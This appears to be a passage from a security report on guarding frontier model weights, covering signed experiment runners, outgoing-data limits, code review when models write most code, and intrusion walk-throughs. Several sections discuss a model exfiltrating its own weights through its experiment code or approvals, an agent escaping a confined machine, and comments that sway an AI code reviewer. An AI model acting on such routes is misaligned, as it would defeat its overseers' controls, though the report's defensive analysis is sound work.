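| Signed runner that accepts only parameters or a restricted language | None, unless the runner needs a new feature | Anything the runner can't express | Whatever the permitted operations can leak |
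| Notebook outside the zone that calls a service inside it | None for the analysis | Bulk data and most new training methods | Access to the service, and to any flaw in it |
| Open experiments on smaller or less sensitive models | None | Confidence that the result holds for the large model | The small model and the research code |

The first arrangement is the rule Thiergart and colleagues set for Weight Enclaves. If approval takes two hours, the fine-tuning researcher waits 20 hours, or two and a half working days, for her ten adjustments. The interpretability researcher can't look at one layer and then pick the next, so he writes a single script that summarises every layer and hopes the answer is in its output. But an intruder with either researcher's password can only propose code. For an organisation that expects attacks from a leading state, that protection is probably worth the slower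 research.

Automated signing removes nearly all the delay. The build service takes the researcher's branch, runs automatic tests, saves the source code and signs the result, and a colleague reads the code the next day. Ten adjustments take about 50 minutes, and the interpretability study proceeds almost as it would in a notebook. But a program that copies the weights needs only 13 minutes, so the theft would be over before the colleague read the code.

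Reviewing code changes after they run only works with a limit on outgoing data. If a person reads every change within 24 hours, and the organisation is willing to lose at most 10 gigabytes (1 percent of a 1-terabyte weights file) before then, all the research servers together can send about 0.93 megabits per second. The limit has to be enforced by network equipment that the research code can't reconfigure. Unreviewed code can also attack the server's operating system, which a bandwidth limit doesn't prevent.

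A signed runner moves the review to a different place. Reviewers examine one program carefully, and researchers then send it requests that contain no general-purpose code. The fine-tuning researcher could set a parameter that triples the weight of the final answer, and adjust it ten times without asking anybody. If she invented a kind of loss that the runner didn't support, she would have to wait for reviewers to approve the new feature. The interpretability researcher's request might look like this:

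```
study:     true-false-07
model:     main, read only
prompts:   set 17 (1,000 true statements, 1,000 false)
read:      activations at layer 40, last token of each prompt
compute:   mean(true) - mean(false)
return:    one list of 4,096 numbers
limit:     64 KB
```

The answer is about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and he can change the layer and resubmit immediately. Forty requests a day at the full 64 kilobytes would send out 2.56 megabytes. At that rate a thief would need more than a thousand years to collect the whole file.

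That limit makes the runner safe. Interpretability researchers often replace a layer's activations to see what changes, but a language that lets them choose a layer's input and read its output can reveal the weights, as the identity matrix did in the previous section. Restricted languages also tend to grow as researchers ask for more features, each one reasonable. If one of those features turns out to run arbitrary Python, the signed runner becomes an ordinary Python interpreter.

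Researchers can analyze results in a Python notebook outside the zone and send requests to a service that runs the model. This works for the interpretability study until the researcher asks for raw activations. If his 2,000 prompts average 1,000 tokens each, the activations from one layer take up about 16 gigabytes, more than RAND's example cap would let the whole cluster send out in a year. The service therefore has to compute the averages inside the zone and return those, which makes it very similar to the runner.

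The fine-tuning job is harder to do from outside, but possible for some kinds of loss. For each training example, the service sends the notebook the probability that the model gave to each correct token. The notebook calculates the new loss and sends back how much the loss would change with each probability, and the service uses those figures to update the weights. With 64 examples of 1,000 tokens per step, the service sends out 256 kilobytes per step, or 256 megabytes in a run of 1,000 steps. Forty such runs would send out about 10 gigabytes in a day, which is the cluster's yearly allowance, so this method is only suitable for short trials.

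Open experiments on a smaller model are the cheapest arrangement and researchers' favorite. A crash caused by a wrongly shaped matrix will usually appear on a small model too, so the fine-tuning researcher can find most of her mistakes there. If anybody can download the small model, its weights aren't worth stealing. The code may still be worth stealing, since Thiergart and colleagues include research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model among the assets to protect.

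Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, so final checks still have to run on the large model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents did far better than two human researchers on the test, but the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

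### Combining the arrangements

An organisation can use different arrangements for different runs. Suppose the team makes 28 of its 40 daily runs on small models and sends eight to the signed runner. The other four need code that must be reviewed before it runs near the weights. At two hours per approval, the team waits a total of eight hours a day instead of 80. This split is a guess, and a team that mostly studies the large model would wait longer.

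Some work won't fit, and the organisation will have to grant exceptions. An exception should replace the missing review with limits that a machine enforces. For the example cluster it could look like this:

```
EXCEPTION for identity interp-unreviewed
    servers:   4 of the 40 interpretability servers
    code:      any branch, if release-builder built and signed it
    source:    the build service saves it before the job starts
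    network:   read from weight storage; write to the output gateway
    output:    20 MB a day for all users together
    review:    a person reads the code within one working day
    ends:      after 30 days, unless the security team renews it
```

The output gateway is a separate machine that counts and logs everything leaving the zone. At 20 megabytes a day, code running under the exception could send out at most 7.3 gigabytes in a year. Adding the runner's 0.9 gigabytes brings the total to 8.2, which is under the 10-gigabyte cap. The end date matters because people rarely ask to have an exception removed. Using four servers instead of 40 gives investigators fewer machines to examine, but it doesn't reduce what can leak, because each server can read the whole weight file.

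This exception breaks the SL5 draft's rule, so a laboratory aiming for SL5 couldn't use it. It seems a reasonable compromise for a laboratory trying to stop criminals and single insiders.

### When a model writes most of the code

The arithmetic above is for changes typed by people. Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the lines of code the company merged to production, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code, which is the kind researchers run near the weights. These are the company's own measurements. Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

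Human review hasn't sped up to match, and Anthropic calls it a new bottleneck. The best outside evidence on what happens next comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied a business software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to its target after ten months, and review changed a great deal along the way:

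| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | Baseline | 2.0 times as many |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an automated AI reviewer examined | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share where a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

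The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. A binary authorization policy can require an approval but can't verify that the approver read the code, so a company could go through this change and still show full compliance with its policy.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring about bugs but provides little evidence about theft, because nobody reverses a change that quietly leaks data until somebody notices the leak. The study covers one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, and the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for the productivity gain.

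*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader survey of pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects, found a smaller effect in the same direction. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of change, including human-written ones.

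Agents also change how people investigate faults. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and it tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Because training jobs hold weights, the admission policy for the example cluster would require a review of every changed setting. If the search took 30 trials and each approval took 15 minutes, the approvals alone would add seven and a half hours. It makes more sense to let an agent reproduce the crash with random numbers in place of the weights and send only the final fix for review.

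### Whether a model should approve changes

Given these numbers, teams may want to let a model approve changes as well as write them. Some developers already use AI for part of the review. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 39 and 46 percent of respondents used AI to draft review comments that a person then handled, and between 13 and 23 percent let it comment on its own.

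The argument for automated review is partly about quality. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. The company looked back at incidents on claude.ai and estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them, all of which its engineers had missed. An automated reviewer also responds in minutes and reads the last change of the day as closely as the first. Human review is weaker than it sounds, since at the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

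The argument against this is that Anthropic's estimate concerns accidental bugs, while an attacker chooses code to get past the reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues list inputs that compromise AI-based code review among the threats that external data can carry, and they consider reliably detecting such content an unsolved research problem. A comment in the code, or a file that the reviewing model opens for context, may be enough to change the model's verdict.

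Attackers can also keep trying. If a model catches 90 percent of malicious changes and an intruder submits ten different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. A human reviewer can also miss a malicious change, but would probably become suspicious by the third attempt. An automated reviewer needs a rule for repeated attempts, such as suspending the account after one serious finding until a person has reviewed the case.

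The third objection is that the author and the reviewer may be the same model. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems, and if the model were trying to get its weights out, its approval of its own change would be worthless. Using another company's model as the reviewer helps, but it means sending research code to a competitor or hosting an outside model inside the isolated network. The SL5 draft also requires dual authorization for operations on protected weights, and at least one of the people involved must hold its highest clearance, a role a model can't fill.

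On balance, a model should be able to refuse any change but approve only some. It can approve runs on small models, and requests to the signed runner if the output limit holds. A person should approve changes to the loader, the runner, the output gateway and the policy itself. These change rarely, so a person has time to read each change carefully for ten minutes, even when agents write everything else.

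### Running agents' experiments outside the zone

Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of this problem by running agents' experiments on confined machines outside the Weight Enclaves. They expect a main user of their standard to be a laboratory close to automating its own research, where the models that need protection also write the experiments.

In practice an experiment would go through four steps:

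1. The model runs inside an enclave, because running it requires the weights.
2. It writes the code for an experiment, which leaves the enclave as text through a controlled interface.
3. A confined machine runs the code, which no person has fully reviewed.
4. The results return to the model as text, and it writes the next version.

Code running in step 3 can't copy the weights because they aren't on its machine. An agent can make hundreds of runs a day this way. Having a person spend ten minutes approving each of 200 runs would take more than 33 hours, so some arrangement like this is unavoidable once agents do much of the research. The model could still send out its own weights disguised as text in step 2, but the draft's physical limit on bandwidth out of the enclave covers that risk.

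The confined machines still need protection. They hold the laboratory's research methods, and an agent that breaks out of one can reach the rest of the isolated network. The limits on privileges must therefore cover network access, and a machine that has run unreviewed code should be wiped before the next experiment.

The arrangement covers experiments that train small models, test new algorithms or analyse the large model's answers. It doesn't cover an agent that fine-tunes the large model or reads its activations, because both have to run inside the enclave. On the example cluster, such an agent could send requests to the same signed runner as the human researchers. Its requests should count towards the same daily output limit, and each agent should have a smaller quota so that a few hundred overnight runs don't use up the limit before the researchers start work in the morning.

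## Testing the whole control against an intruder

No single check on the example cluster stops every intruder, so an assessor has to trace whole break-ins to find where each one ends. The cluster's inference servers run an immutable image, their kernel blocks unapproved files, and its key server requires proof of what each machine booted. The intruder wants the whole 1-terabyte weight file.

### A stolen administrator account and a foreign tool

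The intruder has stolen an inference service administrator's account, including a working login session, and brings his own program for copying the weights.

| What he does | Check that refuses | Check that only logs | Check that detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in to the deployment machine | None | Login system | All the software checks |
| Submits his tool as a job | Controller, because the tool has no signature | None | Kernel, because the job never reaches a server |
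| Copies the tool to an inference server and starts it there | Kernel | None | Controller, because nobody submitted a job |
| Tries to switch the kernel to log-only mode | SELinux | None | Controller |
| Restarts the server with his own kernel | Firmware, and the key server if he gets past the firmware | TPM, which records the kernel | Controller |

The tool never runs, and the logs record several refusals. These may be the team's first warning, because the stolen account passes every login check. The result depends on no administrator being able to change the policy alone, a condition the table doesn't show. If the stolen account could add a hash to the allowlist, the intruder could approve his own tool and the kernel would run it.

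### Five servers out of 500

The kernel's refusal protects only the servers that enforce it. If 99 percent of the 500 servers enforce it, any program can run on the other five. Each of these can read the full weight file, so the intruder needs only one of them for 13 minutes.

The intruder may not know which five servers are unenforced. If he tries servers in random order, he will meet more than 80 refusals on average before he finds one that runs his tool. A script could try all 500 in a few minutes, so the response has to be automatic. If the login system suspends an account after its third refusal, his chance of finding an unenforced server before then is about 3 percent. That estimate doesn't apply if he can read the list of exceptions or if his first foothold is one of the five.

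The percentage of servers enforcing the policy can overstate coverage. A management tool usually counts only the servers that report to it, so a forgotten machine is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The number to report is how many servers can obtain the weights without enforcing the policy, and the target is zero.

The key server can bring the number close to zero if the policy and the enforcing mode are part of the measured boot image. The five servers could still run any program, but they would get no key and so would hold no readable weights.

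### Misuse of programs already approved

Some intruders need few tools of their own. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and others described a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group typically got in through a flaw in a firewall or similar device, then obtained an administrator's password and used tools built into Windows to copy the database of the network's account names and hashed passwords. It rarely used malware, and it deleted selected log entries. In some networks the agencies found signs of access going back at least five years.

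Volt Typhoon copied one of the most sensitive files on each network using programs that the owner had approved, and a thief would like to take weights the same way. But the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services such as energy and water, and industry observers saw it collect passwords and did not see it take other data. The advisory is therefore strong evidence about how an intruder can stay hidden, but weak evidence about how one could move a terabyte of weights.

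On the example cluster, an intruder with root who used only approved programs would get this far:

| What he does | Check that refuses | Check that only logs | Check that detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the weight file from the disk | None, but the file is encrypted | IMA's measurement log, if the copying program hadn't run before | Kernel policy, which allows the program |
| Tries to read the inference server's memory | Yama, and the image contains no debugger | None | Key server |
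| Starts the approved inference server by hand with crash reports on | None | Possibly the key server, which logs another key release | Kernel policy, which checks files and not settings |
| Sends the crash report out with an approved program | None, but the network limits its speed | Network equipment | Kernel policy |

Starting the server by hand is the dangerous step because it sends no request to the controller, which therefore can't compare the settings with the reviewed file. The program is still approved, the machine's measurements are still correct, and an intruder with root can reuse the running job's certificate. The organisation can close this gap by making the launcher read its settings only from the signed image. It also has to lock the operating system's crash settings in that image, since root could otherwise change them.

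### Whether capable attackers simply adapt

Governments strongly recommend allowlisting but rarely support the advice with numbers. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, calls allowlisting "application control" and describes it as one of the most effective ways to protect a system, but gives no measured rate of prevented intrusions. Under its guidance, rules can identify software by hash, by a certificate that names both publisher and product, or by a folder that ordinary users can't change. Rules based on file names or package names don't count, because anyone can change a name.

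An organisation can follow such a scheme and still leave the tools that Volt Typhoon used available to an intruder. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Application control* sets requirements for three levels of maturity. It requires Microsoft's blocklist of commonly abused programs from the second level, and Microsoft's blocklist of vulnerable drivers only at the third.

Sceptics argue that allowlisting just moves a capable attacker on to other methods. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024) supplies much of their evidence. "Living off the land" (LOTL) means using tools already on the victim's machines. Administrators need those tools, so their hashes and signatures are trusted and an allowlist lets them run. CISA's red teams, which attack networks with the owner's consent, often work this way, and the defenders rarely detect them. In some tests they could have taken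 over a whole Windows network while spending almost nothing on tools. A kernel that refuses foreign files does not stop an attacker who never planned to bring his own software.

The same guide still recommends allowlisting because it forces all activity through a narrow path that is easier to monitor. Volt Typhoon's record supports this. The group brought in some software, including the password-stealing program Mimikatz, a tool for capturing a machine's memory, and a proxy for remote control. An enforced allowlist would have blocked these unless somebody had already approved them. In one break-in, the group also downloaded an outdated copy of a genuine Microsoft library. A rule trusting everything from Microsoft would probably have accepted it, while a list of exact hashes would not. When using built-in tools, operators sometimes had to adjust a command and repeat it several times, and each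 attempt can leave a log entry.

But Volt Typhoon stayed hidden for years despite those traces, so the reply depends on how well people and programs read the logs. The disagreement is also about how many approved tools remain. CISA's testers often found administration tools open to every user, and networks whose owners had no record of normal activity. These findings show how loose allowlists fail on office networks, but they are weak evidence about a server that starts the same dozen programs every day, where an extra program would stand out.

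Strict allowlisting therefore probably helps more on a weight server than on an office network, though neither agency tested it on a weight server. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording allowed programs as well as blocked ones. On the example cluster, IMA's measurement log can do this. The log normally records a file once, and again only if the file changes or the machine restarts, which is enough to reveal a rarely used tool.

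### A flaw in the approved inference server

Now suppose the inference server has an unknown flaw in the code that reads customers' requests. The intruder needs no account on the cluster, because he can send a request like any other customer and use the flaw to run his own instructions on the server.

The admission check and the key server made their decisions when the job started, so neither examines the request. IPE blocks new machine code that the request injects, but an intruder can instead reuse code the server has already loaded, and neither IPE nor the Python audit hook reliably catches that. Repeated attestation still passes because no measured file has changed. A confidential virtual machine doesn't help either, since the intruder is already inside it.

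The intruder can't start a separate copying tool, but he doesn't need one, because the inference server can already read the weights and has a network connection. The remaining defence is whatever limits that connection from outside the machine.

A second flaw, in the kernel, could give him root access and let him switch off the kernel's checks, after which he could run any tool. A few years ago an organisation might have assumed that only a state would use an unknown kernel flaw against it, but evidence from 2026 makes that assumption unsafe.

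### AI systems that find kernel flaws

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran AI agents against the latest Linux kernel, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The agents first picked out the 7 percent of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. Within 12 hours they listed 2,308 possible flaws in it. They then built 948 working exploits, each using a separate flaw to give an ordinary user root access. The run cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 per exploit. Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for one exploit of this kind.

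Root exploits cost less than a quarter more on a hardened kernel than on the ordinary one, a smaller increase than one might hope. On an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened kernel that Google uses for a reward programme, the same system produced 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. The runs on the two kernels differed greatly in size, though, and they don't show how soon the system would stop finding new exploits.

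These are OpenAI's own results, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* compared the report to "guerilla marketing" for an unreleased model. It also noted that an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had developed 24 such exploits. Human reviewers also found that 20 of the 200 successes the agents reported in an early run had reached root through a different flaw from the assigned one. Still, many of the flaws were certainly real, because by the end of the ten-day scan and analysis the kernel's developers had patched 61 of them and another 43 had patches awaiting release.

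Other researchers' discoveries point the same way:

- Copy Fail had been in the kernel since 2017. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* reports that Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found it with an AI code-analysis tool. It lets an ordinary user alter the copy of a readable file that the kernel keeps in memory. As with Dirty Pipe, dm-verity would not detect the change, so an approved program could run altered code.
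- GhostLock dates from 2011. According to Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, it gives an ordinary user root in about five seconds, with a reported success rate of 97 percent, and also allows escape from a container to the host.
- An intern at the Singapore firm STAR Labs found a flaw in the kernel's network scheduler with AI help, in his first work on the kernel. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that an AI system called KyleBot had independently reported the same flaw. The intern still found blind spots and failures of reasoning in the AI's work.

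All of these give more power to someone who can already run code on the machine. A flaw in a program that answers network requests is closer to the threat an inference server faces. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit, without human help, that runs code remotely on the file server of FreeBSD, another operating system. None of this measures how many flaws inference servers contain, but vLLM's unprotected pickle connections show that they have had serious ones.

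An organisation should therefore treat a flaw in the inference server as the most likely way past a well-enforced allowlist, and assume that whoever exploits it can soon control the kernel too. OpenAI's researchers similarly advise treating an ordinary account on a machine without the latest patches as equivalent to root if the attacker is well resourced. By that standard, RAND's 21-day limit for security updates at SL2 looks too long. The example cluster can replace its whole image in 8 hours and 20 minutes, so it could apply an urgent kernel fix the same day, after a quick test on a few servers.

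The allowlist still has some value here. OpenAI tested its exploits on ordinary desktop systems, where an unprivileged user can normally start any program. On the example cluster, the kernel would refuse to run the exploit from a file, so the intruder would have to run it inside a program he had already taken over.

Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a lab for fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of odd inputs to make it fail. They built it in less than a day and estimated that the work would normally take several weeks. Before each release, the example cluster's engineers could fuzz the code that reads customers' requests, since every customer can reach it.

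### A harmful change that a reviewer approves

In the last intrusion, an engineer adds a few lines of code to the inference server that hide pieces of the weights in answers to certain customers. Her colleague approves the change, either because they colluded or because he read 200 lines too quickly.

That approval was the only check designed to judge what the code does, and it failed. Every software check after it works correctly, and none blocks the release. The build service signs the binary with accurate provenance, the independent builders get the same hash from the same source, and the log monitor finds a matching build. The controller, the kernel and the key server each accept the release.

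The organisation still has the source code, the names of both people and the date, so it can reconstruct the theft once it suspects one. This record may deter an employee who wants to keep her job, but not a spy who plans to leave the country.

Choosing reviewers at random makes collusion harder. If ten people are qualified and one is the engineer's accomplice, she has a 10 percent chance of getting him. She could withdraw the change and resubmit it until the system picked him, so the system has to keep the same reviewer for a resubmitted change. For the loader and other code that handles decrypted weights, two random reviewers besides the author would defeat a single accomplice. These measures don't help if both reviewers make an honest mistake.

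A harmful release also spreads further than a break-in on one machine. After a full roll-out, it runs on all 400 inference servers, and each can send a different part of the weights file.

### A limit on outgoing data

When approved code is used to steal the weights, the backup is a limit on how much data can leave. This works because the weights are large. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent.

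The hardware limit that Thiergart and colleagues set for Weight Enclaves also depends on the model being much larger than the output the zone legitimately needs to send. To check this for the example cluster, suppose that each inference server produces 5,000 tokens a second and that a token takes four bytes of text. One server then sends about 160 kilobits a second, and all 400 together send 64 megabits a second.

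| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a 250-gigabyte compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second: one server with no limit | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 64 megabits a second: normal output of all 400 servers | 35 hours | 9 hours |
| 1 megabit a second: a strict limit for the whole zone | 93 days | 23 days |
| 160 kilobits a second: normal output of one server | 19 months | 5 months |

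A limit of 1 megabit a second, about what the research servers could send while running unreviewed code, lengthens a theft of the weights from 13 minutes to three months. But it would stop the customer-facing service, which needs 64 times as much. A zone-wide limit of 64 megabits a second would let a harmful release finish the theft in a day and a half.

Each server therefore needs its own limit. An intruder who exploits a flaw on one inference server gets only 160 kilobits a second, and would need 19 months to copy the full weights file. The harmful release runs on all 400 servers, but it can't use their full capacity without replacing every customer's answer. If it hid weights in 1 percent of the output, it would need about 145 days for the full file, or 36 for the compressed version. Rolling out a release to five servers, then 20, then 400 gives the team time to compare its traffic with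 the previous version's.

Two further measures tighten the limit. The zone can send less data, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. Operators can also let inference servers connect only to a gateway that accepts text of limited length and counts it per customer, so that an accomplice with one account can't collect thousands of long answers.

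The limit must not be easy to bypass. Thiergart and colleagues use encrypted physical media for larger transfers between enclaves. Anyone who can approve or carry those drives can take the entire model in one trip, so each transfer needs two people and a record of what the drive holds.

### An assessor's test list

An assessor should run tests rather than rely on documents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* rates an attempt to run a test program as excellent evidence and reading the settings on the live system as good. It rates a screenshot or report of the settings as fair, and a written policy or spoken assurance as poor.

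The guide accepts a representative sample of machines, which isn't enough here. If five of the 500 servers don't enforce the policy, a random sample of 20 misses all five about 81 percent of the time. A script can run the harmless file test on every server, and the assessor can then try the slower tests on a few servers of each type.

| Test | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
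| Start an unsigned program that prints one word, from the disk, from memory-backed storage and inside a container | The kernel refuses each time, and the log names the policy rule | A rule that covers only some folders or users, or a server in log-only mode |
| Submit the approved inference server with one altered setting, then start it by hand with the same change | The controller refuses and names the setting; the hand-started copy ignores it | The organisation approves binaries but not their settings |
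| Give Python a one-word script as an inline command | The launcher rejects it, and another machine receives the log entry | A second copy of Python on the server |
| On a spare server without weights, start an old signed boot loader with a known flaw | The firmware refuses it; with Secure Boot off, the loader starts but the key server withholds the key | An outdated revocation list, or old hashes among the reference values |
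| Run a harmless file signed with a revoked key | The controller and the kernel both refuse it | Stored approvals, or servers that missed the update |
| Open the emergency account, which nobody should have used since the last test | It works only after two people unlock it, a person receives an alert within minutes, and access ends on time | An account with a permanent password, or an alert that nobody reads |
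| Send random data out of the zone from each type of server | The speed stays under the limit and an alarm follows | A second network route that bypasses the limit |

The assessor should also run an approved program with each refusal test. A test file may fail to run because someone forgot to mark it as executable, which would look like a working policy. A log entry that identifies the rule that blocked the file shows that the policy caused the refusal. If no log entry reaches another machine, the test is only a partial pass, because an intruder could keep trying unobserved.

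Code review needs its own test. With management's consent, the assessor can submit a change containing a harmless planted fault, such as a function that returns one number from a dummy weight file, and record whether the reviewer objects. One result is not enough to judge a team, but ten over a year would show whether people read what they approve. The build service must block the planted change from release even if the reviewer approves it.

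Accelerators need testing before they enter the zone. Thiergart and colleagues ask organisations to check a sample on delivery to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, the chip produces valid proofs, and its firmware verification rejects unsigned code.

The Australian Signals Directorate wants allowlist rules checked at least once a year and no exception approved for longer than a year. Both intervals are too long for the example cluster, which could replace its operating system image every week. The script that tries to execute the unsigned file should run on every server after each update, and any server that executes the file should lose its network connection until somebody finds out why.
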